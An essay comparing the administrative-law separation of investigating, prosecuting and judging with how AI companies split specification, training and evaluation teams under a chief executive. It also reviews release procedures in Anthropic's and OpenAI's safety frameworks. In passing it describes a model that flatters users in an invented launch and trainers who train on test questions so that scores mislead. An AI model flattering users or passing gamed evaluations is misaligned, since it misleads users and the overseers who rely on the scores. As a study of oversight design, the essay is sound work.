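# Separation of functions under a leader who can overrule every team

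## Divided teams and the leader above them

Separation of functions is a rule that people who perform one task in an organisation may not perform, direct or advise on a task meant to check it. A firm that bars its bookkeepers from auditing their own books has such a rule. In the United States, the term is used mainly in administrative law, the law that governs federal agencies, where the rule separates the staff who investigate and prosecute a case from the staff who judge it. According to the article *Separation of Functions* (1984), the rule exists to protect independent and objective judging, and Congress imposed it on employees below the agency heads.

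Companies that develop AI models also divide their work. One group writes down how a model should behave, another trains the model, and another tests the result. As in agencies, these separate functions are all under the same leadership. The chief executive can overrule any of the groups, and so can the board, which sits above the chief executive.

### An agency that judges its own cases

Most federal agencies write rules as a legislature does, enforce them as an executive does, and decide disputes as a court does, although the US Constitution gives these jobs to different branches of government. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), a case about an encyclopedia seller, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court thought this mixture was most visible at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

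An FTC memo on the agency's own powers (2025) describes how such a case proceeds. Staff investigate a business, usually out of public view. If the commissioners have reason to believe that the business broke the law, they can issue a complaint. Staff lawyers then prosecute the complaint in a trial-like hearing before an administrative law judge who also works for the agency. The judge writes an initial decision, which either side can appeal to the full Commission. The commissioners then decide whether the business did what their own complaint alleged.

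Lawyers and officials objected to this arrangement well before Congress acted. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), Justice Robert Jackson quoted a committee's 1937 report to President Franklin Roosevelt. The committee thought that having commissioners both prosecute and judge made proceedings less fair. It also thought this damaged public confidence, because people suspect that the commission's final decision is merely a way of rationalising what it had concluded as prosecutor. The committee worried about outside pressure too, because people may properly press a policy-maker for the policy they want but may not press a judge in the same way, and a commissioner is both. It proposed splitting each commission into an administrative section to make rules and bring cases, and a judicial section to decide those cases.

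Another committee, under the Attorney General, reported in 1941 with a narrower diagnosis, which the Ninth Circuit later relied on. The committee thought that an investigator who joined in the judging would bring in facts he had learned privately, without sworn testimony that the other side could cross-examine. It also thought that a person who has "buried himself in one side of an issue" cannot judge it dispassionately. It regarded these defects as personal and psychological, because they come from having done the investigating or the arguing. On that view the remedy is fairly simple, since an agency can keep all its functions so long as different people perform them. A minority of the committee wanted a more thorough split. Congress broadly followed the majority in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and, as Jackson observed, did not require complete separation.

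Whether new people lower down can remove bias depends on which committee was right about its source. They can if it comes from having worked on one side, but not if it comes, as the 1937 committee thought, from a single body's control over both the accusation and the verdict. The Attorney General's committee itself claimed only that independent hearing officers would go far towards solving the problem at the initial hearing.

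Wong Yang Sung's case shows how weak the separation between investigating and judging can be. Immigration officials had arrested him for overstaying shore leave from a ship. The inspector who presided at his deportation hearing had not investigated him, but he did investigate other cases of the same kind, and a colleague whose work he judged one day might judge his the next. There was no separate prosecutor, so the inspector also had to question the witnesses, present the evidence for the charge and, if necessary, add a new charge and hear that too. A committee that studied the immigration service in 1940 had already warned that assigning different inspectors to investigate and hear a case was not enough, because the staff tended towards a common viewpoint. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1946 Act covered deportation hearings and ordered Wong's release.

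In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that combining investigation and adjudication in one agency does not by itself violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A business that wants more protection than due process gives has to rely on a statute.

### What the 1946 Act requires of staff

The relevant rules are in section 554(d) of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. The hearing officer is the employee who presides while the parties present evidence and then writes the initial or recommended decision. This officer may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. The officer also may not be responsible to, or supervised or directed by, an employee who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. Employees who have investigated or prosecuted a case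 may not take part in or advise on the decision in that case, or in one that shares its facts, except openly as witnesses or counsel in the public proceedings.

The ban on supervision guards against fear as much as against bias. In *Marcello v. Bonds*, a later deportation case, a dissenting justice wrote, "Human nature has not put an impassable barrier between subjection and subserviency." He thought the danger was greatest when someone's job is at stake.

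The U.S. Department of Justice's *Section 5—Adjudications* (1947), a guide to the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that later became section 554, explains how this separation affects an agency's organisation chart. Under the guide, hearing officers belong in a unit of their own, and a general counsel who runs the agency's prosecutions may not also supervise them. The general counsel may supervise hearing officers if a deputy runs the prosecutions and answers for them directly to the agency, because the rule depends on who in fact supervises whom. The separation is only partial, since hearing officers may discuss a case with colleagues who had no part in investigating or prosecuting it, and prosecutors may still help to schedule hearings.

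The encyclopedia case established that the rule applies to people based on their actual involvement in a case, not their job titles. Grolier learned during its hearings that the judge had spent about eight years as a legal adviser to an FTC commissioner, while the agency investigated the company on and off. The FTC argued that the rule covers only employees of its investigating and prosecuting branches. Grolier argued that an adviser should be treated as knowing about every case that passed through the agency in his time. The Ninth Circuit rejected both positions. It held that a judge is disqualified if he has had private information about the case, even if he has since forgotten it, or if he has developed a "will to win" by working on it earlier. The court set aside the FTC's order and told the agency to disclose enough about the judge's past work to determine whether he was disqualified.

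These rules do not apply to the agency head, meaning the official or commission members to whom a statute gives the agency's powers.

### The three functions in an AI company

The closest thing an AI company has to an agency's rulebook is the model specification, a document that states how the company's AI model should behave. Some developers call it a constitution. A specification team writes it. A training team then adjusts the model towards it, for example by having the model produce many answers and reinforcing those that fit, so that it gives such answers more often. An evaluation team tests whether the model complies by giving it questions and tasks, grading the replies against the specification, and reporting how often the model departs from it.

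The 1941 committee's worry about people who have buried themselves in one side applies readily to AI development. Engineers who have spent months training a model want it to pass. If they also choose the tests, even honest engineers may choose ones that it passes. People who write a specification and also grade the model may interpret their own rule generously when the model falls short of it.

The danger in sharing private information at a hearing comes from what the investigator tells the judge, but in a company it comes largely from what the evaluators tell the trainers. A team that knows the test questions can train the model on them, and the score is then no longer a guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Information from trainers is often useful to evaluators, because people who know how a model was made have a better idea where to look for faults. Blocking all talk between the teams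 would therefore probably make the testing worse.

A company with a separate specification team also has a separation that section 554(d) does not require. The section separates investigating and prosecuting from judging, but it does not separate writing rules from either. The FTC, for example, makes rules about unfair and deceptive practices and also decides cases about them.

In every company, the specification, training and evaluation teams ultimately answer to the same few people. The chief executive hires and dismisses the heads of the teams, or chooses the people who do, and has the final say on budgets and dates unless the company has arranged otherwise. Companies differ in what they have written down about who decides on a launch. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can remove them. Shareholders elect the board in an ordinary company, but at some AI developers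 a trust or a foundation does.

### Where the comparison is weak

In an agency case, the rule gets much of its force from the presence of an accused party. Grolier faced an order, had lawyers to look for a breach of section 554(d), and had a right to complain of one. If a head of training sits in while the evaluators decide their verdict, nobody in the company has the same motive to object. The users whom a badly behaved model would affect take no part and will probably never hear of the meeting.

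A company has no statutory hearing either. Section 554 applies only where a statute requires an agency to decide on a record after a hearing, and the U.S. Department of Justice advised that an agency which holds hearings merely as its own policy falls outside it. A decision like a model launch might well escape the rule even inside government, because Section 554 leaves out decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections. The department's examples include grading grain, inspecting locomotives and denying pilots' certificates. The reasoning was that the judgment of the person who tested the grain or the locomotive would settle the matter, so a formal hearing would add no protection. Section 554(d) also leaves out applications for initial licences, which Congress thought closer to rule-making than to accusation. A model evaluation is a test, and permission to release a new model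 looks more like a first licence than a penalty. An AI company that separates its teams can borrow the reasons behind the agency rule, but it would be a stretch to claim that the law would require an agency in its position to do the same.

The evaluation team also doesn't correspond neatly to the judge, because its members look for faults, as investigators do, and then decide whether the model passes. Someone who applied the 1941 reasoning strictly might want to split the team in two.

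A business that loses before the FTC can appeal to a federal court of appeals, and whoever loses there can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. Courts usually don't review a company's decision to launch a model. Someone harmed by the model may later sue, but that case would be about the harm and what the company owed the victim, and only incidentally about whether the chief executive should have listened to the evaluation team.

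Agencies also contain people whom their leaders cannot easily push aside. Michaels (2015), in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, argued that political appointees at the top of agencies share power with an independent civil service and an active civil society, and that this rivalry took over some of the work of the Constitution's separate branches. Under the 1946 Act, an agency could remove a hearing officer only for good cause, and a separate body, the Civil Service Commission, decided whether the cause was good. An evaluator at a company ordinarily has no comparable protection. The leader of a company is freer than the head of an agency on almost all of these points.

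### An invented launch

In this invented case, a company's specification says that its model must not flatter users, meaning that it must not praise weak work or agree with a mistaken claim in order to please. The training team has finished a new model. On Wednesday the evaluation team reports that the model fails because it praises far too many of the poor essays and unsound business plans that users show it. The head of training thinks the tests are too harsh and says a repair would take weeks. The chief executive wants to launch on Friday.

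Suppose the company had copied the staff rules of section 554(d). The head of training could not supervise the evaluators, approach them privately about a disputed result, or help write their verdict. She could object to the tests openly, where the evaluators could answer her. Their report would reach the chief executive without interference from the people whose work they had graded. The chief executive has done none of the training or grading, so the 1941 committee's picture of someone buried in one side of an issue does not quite fit. But the chief executive has a deadline to meet and authority over all three teams, and the copied rules would not prevent a launch on Friday.

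## Why agency heads are exempt, and what still binds them

Section 554(d) ends with three exceptions to its separation rules. One covers applications for initial licences, and another covers disputes over the rates, facilities and practices of public utilities and carriers. The third, clause (C), is the agency-head exemption. In the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, it provides that the rules do not apply "to the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency." The 1946 wording was more emphatic, providing that the rules did not apply "in any manner" to the agency or its members.

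The exemption is broad enough that, under the separation rules alone, one official could investigate a business, charge it, hear the evidence and give the verdict. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act*, a 1947 guide for agencies, gives the example of an Interstate Commerce Commission member who directs the investigation of a case and may still decide it with his colleagues. Under section 556 of the U.S. Code, the agency or one of its members may also preside at the hearing in place of an administrative law judge.

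Section 557(b) lets an agency head lawfully overrule an administrative law judge's initial decision. On review, the agency has "all the powers which it would have in making the initial decision". The Department of Justice took this to mean "complete freedom of decision", as though the agency had heard the evidence itself. A court of appeals has much less freedom, because it normally has to accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. An agency may limit its review in a similar way, by announcing that it will consider only questions of law and policy and clear errors of fact, but it doesn't have to.

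### The reasons for the exemption

Congress had heard proposals to go further. According to the U.S. Congress (1946) in its history of the Act, other controversies drew attention away from the 1937 committee's plan for complete separation. In 1938 a Senate committee held hearings on an administrative court. In 1940 Congress passed another reform, the Walter-Logan bill, but President Roosevelt vetoed it, partly because the Attorney General's committee was about to report.

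According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), that committee brought together twelve leading scholars of administrative procedure under Dean Acheson, later Secretary of State. Its findings appeared as the Department of Justice's *1941 Attorney General's Report on the Administrative Procedure Act*. Robert Jackson, the Attorney General at the time, wrote the opinion in *Wong Yang Sung* nine years later.

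One reason for the exemption is that the same authority is responsible for both the prosecution and the decision. The Department of Justice quoted a Senate committee's explanation that "the very nature of administrative agencies" therefore required it. FTC commissioners, for example, can by statute both issue a complaint and decide it. If issuing the complaint disqualified them, nobody could lawfully finish the case. Congress therefore could not apply the separation rules to agency heads without restructuring the agencies. This doesn't mean the agencies were well designed, and Congress has since set up some with a separate prosecutor or a separate judge.

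The argument from policy is stronger. A commission makes policy through its choice of cases and its decisions in them, as well as through rules. Suppose the FTC's commissioners think that a common way of advertising free trials deceives people. They can bring a case against one seller and use the decision to show the rest of the trade where the line is. If a separate tribunal decided the case, it might draw the line elsewhere, and the commissioners would have to answer for a policy that someone else had set. The majority of the 1941 committee resisted complete separation largely because it would divide responsibility in this way. In *When the Curtain Falls* (1981), a study of separation in federal agencies, the law professor Michael Asimow likewise connected the exemption with the head's responsibility for all of an agency's functions. LSU Law's *Agency Head*, a set of notes on administrative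 law, adds a practical reason, which is that a head has so many duties that it may be impossible to isolate whoever makes the decision.

Agency heads also have a political standing that hearing officers lack, since the President appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The Supreme Court later relied on this difference in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), when it required that a politically appointed superior be able to review the decisions of certain patent judges.

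These reasons don't justify everything that clause (C) permits. The 1941 committee thought that bias comes from investigating or arguing a case. A commissioner who reads a staff memo and votes to issue a complaint has done little of either. But one who directs the investigation has done as much as many of the employees whom the rules exclude, and the clause still exempts him. He needs the power to choose cases in order to set policy, but it is hard to see why he would also need to run the factual investigation in one.

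Herz and Stack (2022) report that several Supreme Court justices and prominent scholars think the Constitution forbids any one official or agency from holding more than one of the legislative, executive and judicial powers. Herz and Stack call this the anti-accumulation principle and warn that applying it fully would have vast consequences, because courts would start to police the internal structure of every agency. An agency head who brings charges and then decides them would clearly be open to challenge.

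### One case from complaint to court

A case against the Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington in 1970, shows how the exemption and section 557(b) work together.

FTC staff investigated the schools' advertising, including its promises about the jobs students could get. The commissioners then voted to issue a complaint. Until then, commissioners may talk freely with the investigators, because the commissioners are only deciding whether to proceed. Once the complaint is issued, the staff lawyers become one side in a dispute. In this case, they presented their evidence to a hearing examiner, as the FTC then called its administrative law judges. He heard both sides' witnesses and dismissed the charges.

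An initial decision becomes the agency's own if nobody appeals and the agency doesn't choose to review it, which it may do even when both sides accept the result. In this case the FTC's lawyers appealed, so the Commission that had brought the charges had to decide whether its own examiner had been right to dismiss them.

At this stage commissioners may adopt the examiner's findings, return the case to him, or make entirely new findings from the existing record or fresh evidence. They may not take private advice from the lawyers who prosecuted the case. Those lawyers must make their case in briefs and at oral argument, where the other side can answer. In *Cinderella*, the commissioners reversed the examiner on several charges, explaining that they had read the advertisements themselves and saw no need to review the consumer and expert testimony he had heard.

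The appeals court set the decision aside, partly for that reason. The commissioners could disagree with the examiner about the evidence, but they had to consider it before deciding the case.

The court's other reason was a speech that the Commission's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave to a meeting of newspaper people while the appeal was before the Commission. He said reputable papers should be more careful about the advertisements they carried, and one of his examples was an offer to make the reader an airline hostess through a charm school. The court thought a disinterested observer might conclude that Dixon had to some extent judged the facts of the case before hearing it, and it sent the case back for the Commission to reconsider without him.

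So the FTC could still decide the case, but without its chairman's vote. The court did not object to the Commission judging its own complaint.

### Why a vote to charge does not disqualify

Kuehn (2015) treats the failure to separate functions as one of several kinds of agency bias, alongside conflicts of interest, personal animus or favouritism, and prejudgment of facts, law or policy. Clause (C) exempts agency heads only from the statute's separation rules. The Constitution's guarantee of due process still binds them, and a party can complain under it of the other kinds of bias.

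The law doesn't treat a vote to issue a complaint as a prejudgment, for reasons given in *Withrow v. Larkin*, the 1975 decision that allowed agencies to combine investigation and adjudication. Duane Larkin was a doctor who performed abortions at a clinic in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical examining board held a closed hearing to investigate whether he had practised under another name, split fees improperly and let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions at the clinic. Larkin's lawyer attended but could not cross-examine the witnesses. The board then announced a second hearing, at which it would decide whether to suspend Larkin's licence. A federal trial court stopped that hearing because it thought the board could not fairly judge charges it had investigated. The board responded with formal findings that there was probable cause to believe Larkin had broken the law.

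The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the board. It presumed that officials who judge are honest, and it required the challenger to show that the risk of bias was too high on a realistic view of human psychology. Larkin's lawyer had attended the closed hearing and knew what evidence the board had heard, but Larkin gave no specific reason to think that hearing it had prejudiced the members. The Court also held that the board's findings of probable cause did not show that it had made up its mind. Those findings addressed whether there was enough evidence to go ahead, while the later hearing would address whether the charges were true. Judges routinely decide both questions, as when a judge who has issued an arrest warrant later presides at the trial.

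This comparison is imperfect because a commission, unlike a judge who signs a warrant, picks its cases and directs the staff who build them. It may also look foolish if a costly investigation comes to nothing. Still, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, *Withrow* is the main reason lawyers have accepted for decades that agencies may investigate, charge and decide.

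*Withrow* also allowed that worse facts could lead to a different result. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1980) decided such a case, in which two members of a state board had investigated a man and then testified against him before their fellow members. The three were the only witnesses to the key facts, so the rest of the board had to decide whether to believe him or their own colleagues. The court presumed that everyone had acted in good faith but still held that the risk of unfairness was intolerable. This fits the general pattern LSU Law describes, in which courts tolerate a mixture of investigating and deciding more readily than a mixture of advocacy and deciding.

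Strong views about policy alone do not disqualify a commissioner. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court quoted a treatise's example of a Federal Communications Commission member who is known for opposing concentrated ownership of broadcasters but may still sit in cases about it. Such a member leans towards one result in general but can still decide fairly whether a particular company has done what the agency alleges. The standard is looser still when an agency writes rules. *Bias in Webster* (1994), an article in the *Tulsa Law Review*, notes that courts apply the strict rule against bias to adjudication but not to rule-making. If Dixon had given his speech in support of a new rule on charm-school advertising, he would probably not have been disqualified.

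### Work done before taking office

Clause (C) protects what people do as heads of an agency, but courts have been less willing to extend that protection to their actions before they got the job.

In *American General Insurance v. FTC* (1979), an insurer challenged an FTC order because Calvin Collier, one of the participating commissioners, had earlier worked on the matter as the FTC's general counsel, and the court set the order aside. A year later, the Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to the FTC's judge in the encyclopedia case. Moving to an office that the statute exempts does not make someone neutral in a case where they have already fought for one side.

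*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) concerned a court, but its reasoning might also apply to agencies. As district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille had approved his office's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he refused to step aside from Williams's case and joined the decision that reinstated the death sentence. The US Supreme Court held that due process bars a judge from hearing a case if he earlier had significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision in that case. Castille's participation therefore violated due process even though his vote had not decided the outcome.

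On the record, Castille's part in the prosecution was mostly an approval. A commissioner's vote to issue a complaint is also an approval, so a critic of *Withrow* could argue that the commissioner should have to step aside too. A defender would answer that Castille approved the request as the head of one side, whereas the commissioner screens a proposed case to see whether it deserves a hearing. That answer may not work for every commissioner, since some take a close interest in the cases they authorise. But the Court did not discuss agencies in *Williams*, and it left *Withrow* in place.

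All these limits work better against a member of a commission than against a single agency head. When a court removes one commissioner from a case, the others can decide it. If the law authorises only one person to decide, there may be nobody to take over. LSU Law explains that the biased official may then have to decide the case anyway, under the rule of necessity. The same problem arises when the objection applies to a whole commission. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), cement companies argued that the FTC's members had prejudged the case by telling Congress and the President that the industry's pricing system was illegal. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, partly because no other body had the power to hear the complaint.

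### What the head may hear in private

The exemption lets an agency head judge a case, but the agency's prosecutors still may not advise on the judgment. In 1947 the Department of Justice told agencies that the ban on such advice restricts what both agency heads and hearing officers may ask.

This rule can be awkward in practice because a general counsel who supervises prosecutions will have worked most closely on the difficult and novel cases, which are the cases where the head most wants a lawyer's advice. The department therefore suggested that agencies keep their general counsel out of prosecution altogether, and that they publish the names or titles of the staff the head may consult, to help prove later that they had followed the rule. States have had to solve the same problem. *MAP Chapter 3.7* (2015), part of a guide to administrative procedure in Minnesota, reports that one assistant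 attorney general commonly represents the agency's staff in a licensing case while another advises the board that decides it.

Section 557(d), which Congress added in 1976, restricts private contact with people outside the agency. Once the agency has announced a hearing, interested outsiders and the commissioners or judges may not speak or write to each other privately about the merits of the case. An official who sends or receives such a message must put it on the public record, and the agency can require a party who broke the rule to explain why it should not lose the case. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the ban covered even the President and White House staff.

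Parties have used these rules against commissions. In December 1996 and January 1997, businesses charged by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) filed motions alleging that the division prosecuting them had discussed the merits with the commissioners and their advisers. They said this violated the separation rules, the ban on private contacts and due process.

However, the rules on private contact only limit what others may tell the head while the case is under way. They do not cover what a commissioner learned by directing the investigation, which is the kind of private knowledge that worried the 1941 committee.

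### When the head overrules the hearing officer

When an agency head rejects an initial decision, Section 557 requires the agency to give written findings and reasons on every material issue and to rule on each objection a party has raised. The hearing officer's decision stays in the record with the agency's, so a reviewing court can compare the two.

*Universal Camera v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951) addressed how much the comparison should count. A camera company had fired an employee who had testified against it at a Board hearing. The company claimed it fired him over a quarrel with a manager. The examiner who heard the witnesses believed the company and recommended dropping the case. The Board disagreed and ordered the company to rehire him with back pay. The court of appeals upheld the order because it thought the Board's disagreement with its own examiner could not count against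 the Board.

The Supreme Court held that a court deciding whether substantial evidence supports an agency's decision must look at the whole record, including the examiner's report. The evidence for the agency's decision may look weaker when an impartial and experienced examiner who watched the witnesses reached the opposite conclusion. But the Court declined to make the examiner's findings binding. They deserve most weight where the case depends on which witness to believe, and much less where the agency and the examiner differ about policy. When the case went back, the court of appeals refused to enforce the Board's order.

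An agency head can overrule a hearing officer on any point, but rejecting the officer's finding about who told the truth makes the decision easier to overturn in court. A sensible head will consider that before deciding. This may be the most useful limit, because it influences even heads whom nobody could show to be biased. Under the *Accardi* principle, courts also hold agencies to their own published rules, so a head cannot ignore the agency's procedure to reach a desired result.

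### Which limits have a counterpart in a company

The policy argument for the exemption applies to a chief executive about as well as to a commission. Someone has to make the specification, training and launch dates fit together, and that person will need some authority over all three teams. The argument from the nature of agencies applies less well. A statute names the people who must decide an FTC case, but usually no statute requires a chief executive to decide whether a model is ready. Because the board can nearly always give that decision to someone else, a company has little need for a rule of necessity.

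If the chief executive in the invented launch had promised customers the Friday date a month earlier, that would be at least as clear a prejudgment as Dixon's speech, but no court would take the decision away from the executive because of it. Company law does restrict directors and executives who have a personal financial stake in a transaction. Wanting the company's product to go on sale is not normally that kind of conflict, because the company employs its chief executive to sell products.

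Companies also have no counterpart to the limit on deciding a matter one has personally worked on, although such earlier work is probably common among their leaders. A chief executive who used to lead the training team, or who still takes part in technical decisions about the model, is in much the same position as Collier. A company could require such a person to leave the verdict on that model to someone else, but the leader could drop the rule unless a law or another body enforced it.

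The limits on private contact would be easier to copy. A company could require the head of training to put objections to a test in writing, where the evaluators can see and answer them, and could give the chief executive an adviser who had worked on neither the training nor the tests. Neither step would take much effort or change who makes the final decision. But an evaluator who learns of a private conversation can usually only complain to the people who had it, whereas a party to an agency case can go to court.

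A company could easily copy the duty to give reasons as well. It could require the chief executive to write down why the launch should go ahead despite the failed test, and keep that explanation with the evaluators' report. In *Universal Camera* the examiner's report mattered because a court had to read it and could refuse to enforce the Board's order. In a company the nearest equivalent is a board of directors that insists on seeing the evaluators' report before Friday and is prepared to stop the launch.

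## Who has the last word in AI companies

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive and one other officer make decisions about a model's risks, and the board of directors usually learns of them afterward. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out this procedure in the version that took effect in July. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has a comparable framework in which a group of senior staff advises and the leadership decides. Both frameworks give far more detail about who decides on a release than about who settles the text of the specification or the aims of training.

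### Release decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's own experts first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which describes the capabilities and safeguards of the company's models and explains whether the benefits of going ahead justify the remaining risk. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then read the report and the criticisms. They "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust appoints four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

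The two officers may go ahead despite a bad test result if they conclude that the benefits justify the risk, and the report has to explain why. Anthropic's reasons go to the directors, the trustees, at least 200 employees and, once the company has removed sensitive material, the public. Of these readers, only the directors can order the chief executive to stop. Unlike an agency head's reasons, Anthropic's do not go before a court.

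The board and the Trust have to approve in advance only when what the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In this reasoning, Anthropic concludes that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but that its own model adds little to that risk because competitors' models are already available. The two officers cannot approve the Risk Report by themselves in that case.

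The policy does not assign anyone to judge whether the role was major. Presumably the two officers do so when they approve the report. A chief executive who wanted to avoid the extra approval would therefore have a reason to base the case on the model's own safeguards and mention competitors only in passing. The directors and trustees would receive the report and the staff's criticisms afterwards and could object that the officers had misdescribed their argument, but the model might already be on sale by then.

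Anthropic also doesn't repeat the procedure for every launch. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it starts using a powerful new model only inside the company, it may review that decision afterwards, in the next Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" development and release decisions, which presumably include some launches between reports.

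### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The policy most naturally reads as requiring approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the officer can block a release that the chief executive wants. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two and no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer. Unless Anthropic has arranged otherwise, a chief executive whose release was blocked could try to replace the officer.

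The post also combines functions that a strict separation would keep apart. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it, checks that the company is putting enough resources into it, and receives reports from staff who think someone has broken it. In a federal agency, only the agency head could combine functions in a comparable way. Anthropic has partly guarded against this by giving staff at least one other executive to report to, and a board member receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive.

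The people who have held the post had other senior jobs at the same time. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the October 2024 revision, co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan took over from co-founder and chief technology officer Sam McCandlish. Executives in such jobs know the models well, which helps them judge the risks, but they have probably also helped build the models. A company that applied the standard from Calvin Collier's case at the FTC could hardly give this post to its chief scientist.

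The two officers can propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. However, nearly every step of the policy requires judgment, so an officer who wanted a particular result would rarely need to change the text to get it.

### Release decisions at OpenAI

The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), which covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

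OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, estimates how much risk remains, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

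The leadership decides whether the company has met the thresholds, even though the thresholds look like firm rules. If the group recommends against a release, the leadership can reject that advice and conclude that the safeguards are sufficient. It can also refuse to release a model that the group thinks is ready. If the leaders disagreed, the chief executive, Sam Altman, would decide, since the others work for him.

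This gives OpenAI's advisers a weaker formal position than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares in the decision. The difference may matter less in practice, because whoever has the information often has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, even when someone else has the formal right to make it. A chief executive who has no time to read two technical reports may follow the advisers' recommendation, which would give them much of the real authority. Their influence would be weakest when the chief executive cares a lot about the outcome, for example because a competitor is about to launch.

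OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it assessed its Astra model. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. "Us" could mean the advisers, the leadership or both, so even an outsider who knows the official decision process cannot tell from such a statement whether the leaders agreed with their advisers or overruled them.

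Laws have started to affect what companies write down about these decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has sections on when to accept a risk, who is responsible for managing it, and how the company approves changes to the framework. OpenAI said its earlier Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

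If OpenAI's board stepped in on a safety or security decision, its directors would have to consider only the company's mission, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI accepted this condition from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Failures outside the frameworks

Neither company's framework would ordinarily apply to the flattery in the invented launch. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns elsewhere, for instance in its usage policy. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm. Under these documents, OpenAI's chief executive could launch the flattering model on Friday without having to reject a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic's could launch it without the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval.

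It makes sense to reserve an elaborate procedure for the worst risks, because a company that sent every failed test to its most senior people would overwhelm them, and they would probably start approving reports without reading them. But most of a specification concerns ordinary conduct, such as honesty, tact and how to handle a political question. An evaluation team will therefore often report failures for which the company has not published who decides, and the chief executive then decides simply because he or she runs the company.

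### The text of the specification

Anthropic published its current specification, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. In the preface, the company calls the document "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and says it aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with the constitution. So if a detailed guideline on medical questions conflicts with the constitution, staff should change the guideline. The preface doesn't settle who may change the constitution, and by its own terms it is not part of the official text.

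The constitution deals with authority mainly in its section on safety. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build products on it, and users. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes get the final say". The passage does not identify an officer or a committee, and it leaves open whether the chief executive can rewrite the specification alone.

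The constitution's authorship doesn't show who has the last word either, because a company can let its staff write a document and still keep the right to approve it. Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and Kaplan was among those who made significant contributions. Kaplan has also held the office that approves releases, an overlap that a strict separation between the specification and evaluation teams would rule out.

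In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi writes that the first question to ask about any constitution is how and when its authors will amend it. He proposes that Anthropic always consult Askell, the lead author, and the latest Claude Opus model about a change, and announce publicly when it overrules either of them. The company's leaders could still change the text, but outsiders would see when they had done so against the lead author's advice, much as a hearing officer's decision stays in the record when the agency head rejects it.

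The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, makes a broader complaint in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. It argues that the constitution instructs a model but gives users no assurance of protection and no way to object. It contrasts this with the US Constitution, whose framers separated powers because they expected people in government to make mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic wrote its document mainly to shape how a model behaves. Still, if the evaluation team tests against the constitution, it matters a lot who can change it after a bad result.

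OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec. The company's Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards against severe harm, so a change to the Model Spec's guidance on flattery would not normally need the group's recommendation. The chief executive can decide on the change and the board can overrule him, as with any other matter that a company's leaders have not delegated.

### Going round the official process

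One passage in Anthropic's constitution for Claude could affect a leader. If an individual or group inside the company tries to bypass its official processes for deciding how to train, oversee, deploy or correct Claude, the model should stop treating that person or group as legitimate and should not support their attempts to correct it. The passage makes no exception for the chief executive.

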